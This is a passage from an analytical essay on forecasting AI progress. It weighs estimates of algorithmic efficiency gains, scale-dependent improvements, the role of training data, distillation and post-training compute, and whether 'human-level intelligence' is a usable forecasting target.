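| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main result | Statistical fit | 6× | 2× to 50× (across model families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, simple regression | Statistical fit | 20× | 7× to 40× (95% interval) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct observation | Trend at fixed capability | 10× | 2× to 400× (spread of estimates) |
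| Scher, median | Trend at fixed capability | 16× | Not given |
| Scher, overall judgement | Trend plus judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80% interval) |

(The image figure is not from Ho's table. His interval for the 2024 study is wider than the published one because it uses updated data.)

The ranges are enormous because few models have both a known training compute and a score near the chosen level. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold monthly gain continued for a year, the total gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million times. The estimates also differ in what they cover, since the 2024 study looks only at pre-training while the later ones include some post-training. A forecaster might therefore choose not to average them, and Ho doesn't. His own guess, with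 post-training included, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

### Labs with more compute may also have better methods

More data would narrow these ranges, but it would not remove a bias that Parker Whitfill pointed out. Developers choose how much compute to use, and their choice may depend on how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works through the case of training data alone, where the true relationship is

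ln L = constant − β ln D − gY − βε

Here L is the loss, β is the benefit of more data, g is the yearly improvement, and ε is how far one developer's methods are ahead of that year's average. The rate of progress is g/β. Analysts outside the lab cannot observe ε, so they have to leave it out.

If the labs with the most data also have the best methods, loss falls as D rises for two reasons, and the analyst attributes the whole drop to data. The estimate of β is then too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. A lab with better methods may instead train on less data because it is already ahead and sees no need for more, in which case the analyst overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between methods and data gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%. These estimates depend on how much he let methods vary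 between labs.

Whitfill offers one piece of evidence about the direction of the bias. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection caused the whole difference, their rate would be nine times too high in log terms, and 3× a year would shrink to about 1.1×. He calls this correction a first pass, and it is probably much too large. The experiments measure how fast loss falls towards the irreducible floor E, but the preferred version of the 2024 fit has no floor. Total loss falls proportionally far more slowly than the part above the floor, so that fit would give a small β even without selection. Dropping E should also shrink g, leaving g/β roughly unchanged, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report that including E made little difference to their halving time. The general objection still holds, though, and one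 remedy Whitfill suggests is to run experiments that set compute or methods directly.

### Taking a language model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments of that kind at MIT. They started from the estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which they give as a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the inventions responsible. (Halving every eight months for eleven full years would in fact give more than 90,000-fold, so the target itself is loose.)

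The first experiments were ablations, in which the experimenter replaces one component of a working model with an older alternative and measures how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. The test model had only 3.6 million parameters and was a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

- A newer arrangement of normalisation, the step that keeps numbers inside the network within a workable range, gave a gain of 1.87×.
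- The AdamW optimiser, a rule for adjusting parameters during training, gave 1.67× over plain gradient descent.
- Rotary encoding, which tells the model where each token stands in the text, gave 1.44× over the original method.
- A newer activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer, gave 1.17×.
- Different schedules for the size of the adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5%.

None of these comes close to explaining thousands, and together they did less than their separate gains imply. The team compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual design for language before 2017, which reads text in order and carries a running memory. Multiplying the separate improvements predicts a gain of 21.7×. The measured gain was 7.9×. For the components added to Transformers since 2017, multiplication predicts 3.55× and the fitted curves gave 1.33×.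 (Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7×, so the smaller number is rather uncertain.)

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by analogy with putting an old engine in a modern car. The engine may run worse there than in the car it was designed for, so the swap exaggerates how much the new engine contributed. Whatever the reason, a forecaster cannot assume that a 3× gain and a 2× gain combine to give 6×. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenisers and a design called mixture-of-experts brought the total for small models to about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

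### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues propose that the rest appears only in larger training runs. To allow for this, they define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) instead of a single number. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). The improvement is scale-dependent if f(C) varies with C, and a constant multiplier otherwise.

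On a log-log plot of loss above the irreducible floor against compute, each method is a straight line sloping down to the right. The horizontal distance between two lines shows the gain, meaning how much less compute the better method needs to reach the same loss. This gain is constant if the lines are parallel, but keeps growing with compute if the newer method's line is steeper.

The MIT team trained a series of LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million. The lines were not parallel. Loss above the floor fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for modern Transformers. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain gives

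f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. On the fitted lines the gain is 7.9× at a loss of 3.4 above the floor, 29× at a loss of 2.5, and about 77× when extended to the training runs of 2017. A Transformer with its older components put back had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. Seven years of tinkering with components had moved the line a little without tilting it much.

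A second scale-dependent change was the move to Chinchilla's proportions. The earlier recipe, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, put most of any extra compute into a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the move, rather than measuring it, by putting both recipes into the Chinchilla law. By their formula, Kaplan's error made little difference at the scales he could test but mattered more as runs grew. The gain is 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 (their figure for 2023), and about 18× at 10^24.

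The 3.7× figure may be too high, because the calculation uses the constants DeepMind published. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, it comes to about 2.4×. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice, which nobody has established for many of the models.

### How two changes make up 88% of the gain

Extending the fitted lines to 2023 and including a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, taken from other studies, gives a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. Each change's share of that gain is the logarithm of its own factor divided by the logarithm of the total.

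| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's recipe | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes contribute 3.12 of the 3.53 orders of magnitude, or 88%. Using the corrected Chinchilla constants would change neither the total nor the 88%, because Gundlach and colleagues got the 352× by dividing the gain from the LSTM to the Transformer with older components, about 1,309×, by 3.7. A smaller Chinchilla gain would only increase the share from the switch to Transformers. The total of 3,360× over eleven years is about 2.1× a year. It falls short of the 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to data, tokenisers, smaller inventions or errors in their slopes.

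If this is right, most of what appeared in the statistical fits as a steady flow of inventions came from two inventions and a large increase in compute, which grew about 4.1× a year in notable training runs over the period. The date was the only variable in the fits that could account for the widening gap between Transformers and LSTMs, so the gap appeared as progress over time.

### Progress compared with what?

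When the lines have different slopes, the rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. Suppose an old method gains 1 point on a test for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^15 FLOP, and a new method gains 1.5 points. A developer switches to the new method in year 0 and then raises compute a hundredfold every three years, changing nothing else.

| Year | Compute used | Compute the old method would need | Gain over the old method | Gain over the new method |
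|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^17 | 10^18 | 10× | 1× |
| 3 | 10^19 | 10^21 | 100× | 1× |
| 6 | 10^21 | 10^24 | 1,000× | 1× |

Efficiency improves by about 2.2× a year when measured against the old method, but not at all when measured against the new one. The second result is a fair description, because the developer has invented nothing since year 0. A smaller developer still training at 10^17 FLOP in year 6 gains 10× from the same switch.

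Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern with real designs, using a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network processes each token. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers.

This affects compute-based forecasts because their compute requirements assume the methods of a particular year. Cotra stated hers for the methods of 2020, when the leading language models were already Transformers. Lowering such a requirement at a rate measured against LSTMs would count the Transformer's growing advantage twice, because the scaling laws of 2020 already include it.

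In the formula for effective compute, the efficiency term A now depends on compute, C, as well as on the date. A forecaster who assumes A depends only on the date may never notice the mistake while compute grows at its usual pace, because A keeps rising at the expected rate. When spending levels off, A grows more slowly and the forecast is too high.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, uses an earlier version of the MIT results to estimate roughly how much efficiency gains depend on growing compute. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every thirteen months. Even the slower rate is a generous guide to future progress with frozen compute, because nearly all of the 155-fold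 gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The article also raises the possibility that larger runs open up kinds of improvement that nobody has yet seen, so slower progress at fixed compute in the past doesn't strictly imply slower progress at fixed compute later.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs reached only about 10^17 FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their lines by about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023. Over that distance, a small error in a slope becomes a large error in the gain. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the lines at their measured height at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes the 22,000× they set out to explain, so rough agreement with that figure is weak evidence.

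The published error on the exponents is at most 0.001, but it covers only how well the lines fit the points and leaves out any error from uneven tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and had largely stopped working on LSTMs by then. The team acknowledges that tuning LSTMs as thoroughly at every size might reduce the difference in slope. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation the team tried, so the 88% figure is more robust than the 3,360× figure. All of the variations still depend on the lines staying straight well beyond the range of the experiments.

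Some of the omissions suggest more scale-dependence. The MIT team treated mixture-of-experts as a constant 2× gain, whereas Forethought cites one study that estimates 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20× at 10^20, with the gain rising with compute in both. The team also ran no experiments on training data and covered no inventions after 2023, and these omissions could point either way. The largest gap is post-training. Ho estimates that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10× on some benchmarks, but developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to plot f(C). Forethought expects reinforcement learning to work better at scale, partly because a model must sometimes succeed before a developer can reward its successes, but acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive.

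*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests by Josephson's group at the University of Chicago on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that the group expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5×, compared with 10× to 50× for the Transformer at large scale. The Transformer figure comes from the literature, and the group trained at only one size, so this supports the ranking of the improvements more than the slopes. Josephson also gives multi-query attention as an example of how a small test can mislead. It saves memory, but when it appeared in 2019 researchers tried it mainly on models too small for memory to matter, so its value became clear only later.

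In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, about a hundred times the compute of the largest LSTM runs. They used one published recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and scored the models on fairly easy multiple-choice tests. Better recipes alone improved efficiency by 1.24× a year, and recipes and data together by 1.57×. Gundlach's account predicts this result for modest budgets, since every recipe was already a Transformer, but the same result would be expected if the 3× estimates were too high. Patel and Han list gains that appear only at larger scale as one reason for their lower figure, but they did not show that the multiplier rises towards the frontier.

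### What Byrnes and Ho make of it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts most of the MIT account in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He argues that the eight-month halving is mostly an artefact of comparing ever larger Transformers with LSTMs. He thinks the core learning algorithm has improved by probably less than 10× since the Transformer arrived, or about 30% a year. He counts other advances separately: longer context windows, better data, engineering for particular hardware, and changes such as training models on human feedback, which add abilities instead of saving compute.

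Forecasters who multiply compute by efficiency can count gains in the hardware category twice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress ran at about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes some double counting. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their rated speed, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then get back to 60%, they may well record a 1.5× improvement in efficiency, but a forecaster who assumed 60% throughout has already counted that gain as compute.

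As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes splits this reduction into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the learning algorithm, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from data. He chose these factors to show that his explanation can fit the total, rather than measuring them, and he warns that he is no expert in training language models. Still, 5× over seven years is 1.26× a year, close to the 1.24× that Patel and Han measured months later.

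Ho is less convinced that scale-dependence explains most of the recorded progress. He finds it implausible that algorithms alone made DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, as 10× a year over six years would imply, and he thinks growing compute and better data account for the rest. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that data is the main source of the gains. But Ho is wary of relying on one paper with small experiments. He also says that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which an advantage that widens only as runs get larger can't explain.

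## Whether data is a separate factor

Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks better training data probably explains why models improved while training compute barely grew. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues more broadly in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters estimate how much of AI progress came from compute and call the rest algorithmic, when much of the rest comes from data. If he is right, the efficiency term in a compute-based forecast largely reflects data, which developers have to collect, buy or generate, and the term will keep growing only while they can get more data.

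### Millidge's case and a partial test of it

Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). He describes their architecture and training setup as practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far more capable. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Alibaba gave Qwen3 a lot of synthetic text (written by one AI model to train another), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge also points to the money labs spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to write and label examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion when he wrote, and he believes most of it came from AI labs. Some of the newer spending goes on training environments, such as working copies of shopping or travel websites in which a model practises a task.

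The Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and training on more tokens takes more compute. Millidge concedes that he has no detailed evidence and is arguing from experience in the field. He suggests training both an old and a new recipe on both an old and a new dataset, with compute held fixed.

Patel and Han came close to running that test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models with each year's recipe, from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, on each year's text collection. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, holds about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is drawn from a scrape of the whole web, filtered by a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model.

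| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain at 10^19 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 3.7× |
| Newer text | 12.0× |
| The two gains multiplied | 44× |
| Both changes measured together | about 15× |

The last figure compounds the joint rate for recipes and data, 1.57× a year, over six years. It is only a third of the product of the two separate gains, so a forecaster who multiplied them would have overstated the total threefold. Because the separate gains don't multiply to the joint gain, data's share also depends on which change is counted first. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, newer text accounts for 92% of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale when counted first and 52% when counted second.

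Patel and Han nevertheless call the two gains mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add in test points may not multiply when expressed as compute gains. Patel and Han also trained only one model for each combination, so the interaction between recipe and data can't be separated from noise in the remaining 12%.

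Their ratio of data gains to recipe gains may not hold at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so a developer has to choose its training text carefully, while a large model can train on mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves too little text for a very large run, so the developer has to repeat the same pages many times. Many improvements in model design matter mainly because they keep huge training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't appear at 10^19 FLOP.

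Which data is better depends on the test. The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText in these experiments, probably because most of the test questions were in ordinary English prose. Millidge compares recent progress to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. He expects Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill nobody tests because it isn't needed. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from training that matches the tests more closely. Ho would lower estimates of progress only slightly for this, since models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

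### Why Ho is not fully convinced

Ho calls Millidge's argument the best he knows for the importance of data, and he finds the part about synthetic text and learning from larger models the most persuasive. But he is unsure whether these methods can account for the measured progress, because some studies estimating algorithmic progress tried to exclude models trained in those ways and still found extremely fast rates. Ho and his co-authors once split progress into getting more from each token and getting more from each parameter. Most of it came from tokens, as Millidge would predict, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

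Part of the disagreement may come from how progress is measured. The estimate of 3× a year that Gundlach's team at MIT tried to explain came from prediction error on standard texts. Training a model on worked mathematics problems can greatly raise its mathematics score without helping it predict an encyclopaedia article. The kind of data Millidge describes could therefore account for little of the 3× but much of the faster rates, from 6× to 20×, that researchers get from benchmark scores. Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, wrote in an online discussion that the team does not claim that data must account for what their experiments left unexplained, or make any claim about the causes of capability gains more broadly.

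A dispute over DeepMind's Gopher, a language model from 2021, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether data or algorithms explain a model's performance. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on an essay by Steven Byrnes, points out that Gopher matched two families of models from 2023 on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of their compute. None of the developers had used distillation or paid for specialised data, so the commenter took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about twenty times as much text from books as the other models were trained on. He thought undisclosed methods could also explain the result, and nobody in the exchange could settle the question. The older model also needed less compute than the newer ones, which a trend line that depends only on the date cannot represent.

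### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In distillation, developers train a small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The outputs may be finished text or the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible word. Probabilities are more informative because the student also learns how well other words would have fit. If the text contains "sofa", for example, the student learns that "couch" would have done nearly as well and that "giraffe" would not.

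DistilBERT, a 2019 compressed version of Google's language model BERT, is an early example. By Epoch AI's figures, it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The amount of compute saved depends on how one counts the compute used to train BERT, whose outputs DistilBERT was trained to match.

| Compute counted | Amount (BERT = 1) | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
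| Student only | 0.03 | 33× |
| Student and a tenth of the teacher, if ten students share it | 0.13 | 7.7× |
| Student and the whole teacher | 1.03 | none |

Even the first row overstates the student's efficiency, because the student is slightly worse than BERT, and training a model from scratch to that lower standard would have taken less compute than training BERT did. Researchers usually record only the student's compute, so a distilled model in their data looks like a large gain in efficiency.

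That way of counting is sensible for estimating how soon a small company could match a leading model whose outputs it can obtain, but wrong for estimating how much compute anyone needs to reach a capability for the first time. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP. Distillation can reproduce most of the resulting model's capability with less compute, but, as Ho notes, it doesn't let a developer get further than before with another 10^25 FLOP. Compute-based forecasts predict when a capability will first be reached, so basing them on an efficiency trend measured on distilled models will make their dates too early.

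The rule has exceptions. A developer can let a model work on problems for a long time, keep the correct answers, and train the next model to reach them quickly. The student may then do better than its teacher when both have the same amount of time. Ho also thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a leading reasoning model, from the larger GPT-4.5.

Distillation also makes efficiency depend on compute. Adopting it gives small models a one-time efficiency gain. After that, the small "student" models improve about as fast as the large "teacher" models whose outputs they train on, so growth in the largest training runs is recorded as efficiency growth among small models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes proposes that this is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality has been falling about threefold a year. If the largest runs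 stopped growing, much of that decline would presumably stop a little later.

### What "training compute" leaves out

Post-training used to need so little compute that forecasters could ignore it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the usual ratio of pre-training to post-training compute at 100 to 1 until about September 2024. Developers then learned to use reinforcement learning effectively on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers train reasoning models this way.

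Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. Its analysts think this is why GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 at coding and search despite a smaller final training run. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and post-training data than it had time for while rivals were catching up.

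GPT-5 is a counterexample to "more training compute, better model" if training compute means only the final run, but probably not if it includes all the compute OpenAI used for development. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If those experiments produced the better methods, a forecaster who counts only final runs will record the result of heavy computing as algorithmic progress.

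Epoch AI expected the saving in compute to be temporary. Post-training compute started at about 1% of pre-training compute and could grow tenfold every four months, so it could match pre-training in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would roughly double total training compute. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

The evidence so far fits that prediction. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives an unattributed duration of 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Nvidia rates chips of this generation at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second,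 so 100,000 of them could perform at most 1.9 to 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. The same calculation with Epoch AI's estimate of the chips and days used for GPT-4.5 gives 0.3 to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. If OpenAI kept its chips equally busy in both cases, Astra used about 1.4 to 8 times as much compute as GPT-4.5. I would not rely on the exact ratio, since nobody has confirmed the duration. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits both pre-training and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the total how much of the growth went to each.

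A model's capability can also depend on how much compute it uses to answer. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much compute as one with 100 tokens. The longer answer is often better, although the training compute is the same. OpenAI reports each of Astra's scores as the maximum at any effort setting. A model like this has a range of capability instead of a single level, and an analyst who plots its best score against training compute will attribute the benefit of longer answers to efficiency.

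### When compute can produce data

Reinforcement learning turns compute into training data, since the model learns from its own successful attempts. This works best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Even there, people still have to write the problems and the checker. Millidge also counts the recent success of reinforcement learning as partly a data breakthrough, because better training text produced models that solved enough problems to learn from.

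*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a way to pretrain models without human text. One model writes short programs that output strings of bytes, and a second learns to predict those bytes. The first is rewarded for strings at the limit of what the second can predict, so the exercises get harder as the second improves. The researchers tested whether the second model would get predictably better at predicting natural data, which neither model had seen, as self-play compute increased. Buș (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își schimbă regulile de învățare*, a news report on work at Tel Aviv University and Stanford that matches this description, says that prediction did improve with compute on data including language, images, music and DNA. According to the report, the researchers caution that a model trained only on generated sequences cannot learn facts about the world. Such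 a model could not learn the date of a treaty or the side effects of a drug, however much compute it used.

Studies disagree about whether synthetic exercises make training more efficient when ordinary text is available. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a one-billion-parameter model, first trained on artificial formal languages, reached the same final loss with 33% fewer tokens. But *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) directly compared using compute for synthetic exercises with using it for natural-language text, and found that the text did as well or better in every case. Synthetic exercises helped when added to a small amount of real text, but the benefit shrank as that amount grew. This suggests that they can partly make up for a shortage of real text but are a poor substitute for text a developer already has.

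Professional judgement is harder to generate because often no program can score it. 姚 (Yao, 2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场* (*Science and Technology Daily*, China), describes a model that the data company Snorkel AI and a New York cancer hospital built to find patients with HER2-positive disease. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records, and software did most of the labelling by applying them in bulk. The results were checked and refined against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand, so the standard of correctness still came from specialists. The final model was 93% accurate.

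OpenAI evidently still wants some of its data from people. *Des prestataires chargés de former l'IA d'OpenAI ont été licenciés*, citing 404 Media, reports that contractors who review ChatGPT's output are barred from using AI in their work and that some were fired for doing so. Byrnes argues that companies probably would not spend billions of dollars a year on expert data unless it improved their best models. The spending also suggests that they could not get the same improvement more cheaply by generating the data themselves, though firms in a race may overpay.

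### The data shortage in late 2026

Yao cites an Epoch AI estimate that, at the current rate of use, developers will use up nearly all the good public human text between 2026 and 2032. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Yao also cites, names compute, algorithms and data as the three drivers of frontier AI and warns that a shortage of high-quality language data may limit progress.

It is less clear that a shortage of data has already slowed anyone down. In 2025 many people blamed disappointing returns from larger pre-training runs on a lack of decent text. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) observed that the public evidence would fit equally well if more text of reasonable quality had stopped helping much. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* disputes that the returns were disappointing. It estimates the benefit of extra pre-training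 from eight Llama 3 models of different sizes and finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. On that view, companies moved their money to post-training because it was cheaper, and the pause in pre-training growth is weak evidence of a shortage.

Filtering cannot keep improving data as it has, though. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and choosing more carefully from a fixed stock can improve it only so far. New web pages also add less than they used to. Kumari, in *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?*, reports a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly 490,000 pages. About 10% of the pages in its July 2026 sample showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Repeated training on unselected AI text can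 make models worse, a process known as model collapse. However, developers do select their training text, and the synthetic text they commission for a purpose differs from what a web crawler happens to collect.

Published research has not yet established whether synthetic text can extend a large pre-training dataset without loss. Patel and Han did not test this, but they see no particular reason to expect it to fail. If the gains are limited, however, they expect the main source of pre-training progress to stall.

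### Two factors, three or more

Two factors can be enough to describe past progress. Ho uses "software progress" to cover data and methods together, and a single efficiency term works if nobody needs to separate them. Progress can be divided further where the records are detailed enough. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used Shapley values to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data.

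Forecasts need data as a third factor because data can stop growing or improving for reasons that don't affect compute or algorithms. On Patel and Han's figures, efficiency would grow by 1.24× a year instead of 1.57× if text stopped improving. A forecaster who used a single efficiency term would have no reason to expect this slowdown. Forecasts also need a separate limit on the quantity of text, because in the Chinchilla law a larger model doesn't reduce the loss that comes from limited data.

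Three factors are too few for current systems. Pre-training, post-training and answer-time compute have different returns and different room to grow, so a single total in FLOP does not show what a developer gained by moving compute from one to another. Some changes have no compute-equivalent gain. Byrnes gives the example of the ability to process images as well as text, which a text-only model would not gain with any amount of compute.

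Adding a data term to a forecast doesn't make data independent of compute, because developers can use compute to generate training data, either with a teacher model or through a model's own practice. How well this works varies by task. For programming and mathematics, a forecaster can treat much of the data supply as growing with compute, once suitable problems and checkers exist. For medicine, law or recent events, part of the supply grows only as fast as people can record what they know, so the forecaster needs to estimate that part separately.

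## Whether "human-level intelligence" is a usable target

Even with reliable, separate figures for compute, algorithms and data, a forecaster would still need to choose a capability to forecast. The usual choice is "human-level intelligence" or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that spread in the 2000s for systems with broad abilities, as opposed to "narrow" ones built for one kind of task. Critics argue that neither term describes anything whose required compute a forecaster could estimate in FLOP.

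### The objection, premise by premise

The argument runs as follows.

1. A compute-based forecast needs a threshold.
2. "Human-level" names no single quantity that rises with training compute.
3. AI systems exceed people at some tasks while failing at others, so they never simply draw level.
4. Therefore no one amount of compute corresponds to human-level intelligence.

Compute-based forecasting needs a threshold, and few people dispute that AI abilities are uneven. But the conclusion is ambiguous, because "no one amount" of compute could mean that no amount would do or that several would.

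"Human-level" could refer to any of several targets, each with its own compute requirement and date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best system would match a competent professional at five of ten tasks with 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, at nine with 10^29, and at all ten with 10^32. If developers have 10^26 FLOP today, and effective compute grows tenfold every two and a half years as in Bio Anchors, machines match professionals at five of the tasks now, at nine in seven and a half years, and at all ten in fifteen. A target has no date only if it includes a task that the system can't do for some reason other than a lack of compute.

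### Vague, multidimensional or ambiguous

Complaints about "human-level" tend to mix up vagueness, multidimensionality and ambiguity, which need different remedies.

A term is vague if it has no sharp boundary. No exact height makes a person tall, though many people clearly are or aren't. A forecaster can handle vagueness by giving a range of thresholds or stating a single cut-off.

A term is multidimensional if it covers several quantities and there is no rule for how much of one makes up for a lack of another. Rankings of cities by quality of life have this problem. Measuring each quantity better won't solve it, because the weights for combining them would still be missing.

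If "human-level intelligence" is ambiguous, it has several separate meanings, and a forecaster only has to choose one. But two forecasters who choose differently may give different dates without disagreeing about anything.

A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but can do nothing else, so it clearly doesn't have human-level intelligence. The vagueness of the term does no harm here, because we can easily distinguish human-level arithmetic from human-level ability at everything. Averaging the calculator's abilities into one score is harder. Suppose a person scores 1 on each of a hundred tasks. A calculator that does sums a million times faster and scores 0 on everything else averages 10,000, or 0.01 if we cap every score at 1. The capped average is sensible, but we chose the cap because we already knew what the answer should be.

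People once took chess for a test of general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) uses it as an example of a shifting standard, because observers regarded mastery of chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it. A forecaster in the 1960s who treated chess as a stand-in for human-level intelligence could have correctly predicted the year of Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov without having any idea when a machine would hold a conversation.

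A frontier language model of 2026 raises all three problems. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports the view of four academics there that such models win olympiad gold medals and solve PhD-level problems in several fields. Yet Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that AI systems still struggle with things people do without effort, such as reliably interpreting everyday visual scenes. The model matches people at many tasks but not all, so it falls in the blurred region. Its rank also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If a model scores 3 at mathematics and 0.5 at practical judgement, where a professional scores 1 at both, it averages 1.75 with equal weights, which is above human level. If mathematics gets only a tenth of the weight, it averages 0.75, which is below. Whether the model is "human-level" also depends on whether the speaker means conversation, examinations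 or holding down a job.

The weights given to different tasks affect a comparison only when each side is better at some of them. If a system beats professionals at every task on a list, it ranks above them whatever weights we use. A forecaster can therefore avoid the weighting problem by setting that as the target, but the date then depends entirely on whichever task machines master last.

### Legg and Hutter's single scale

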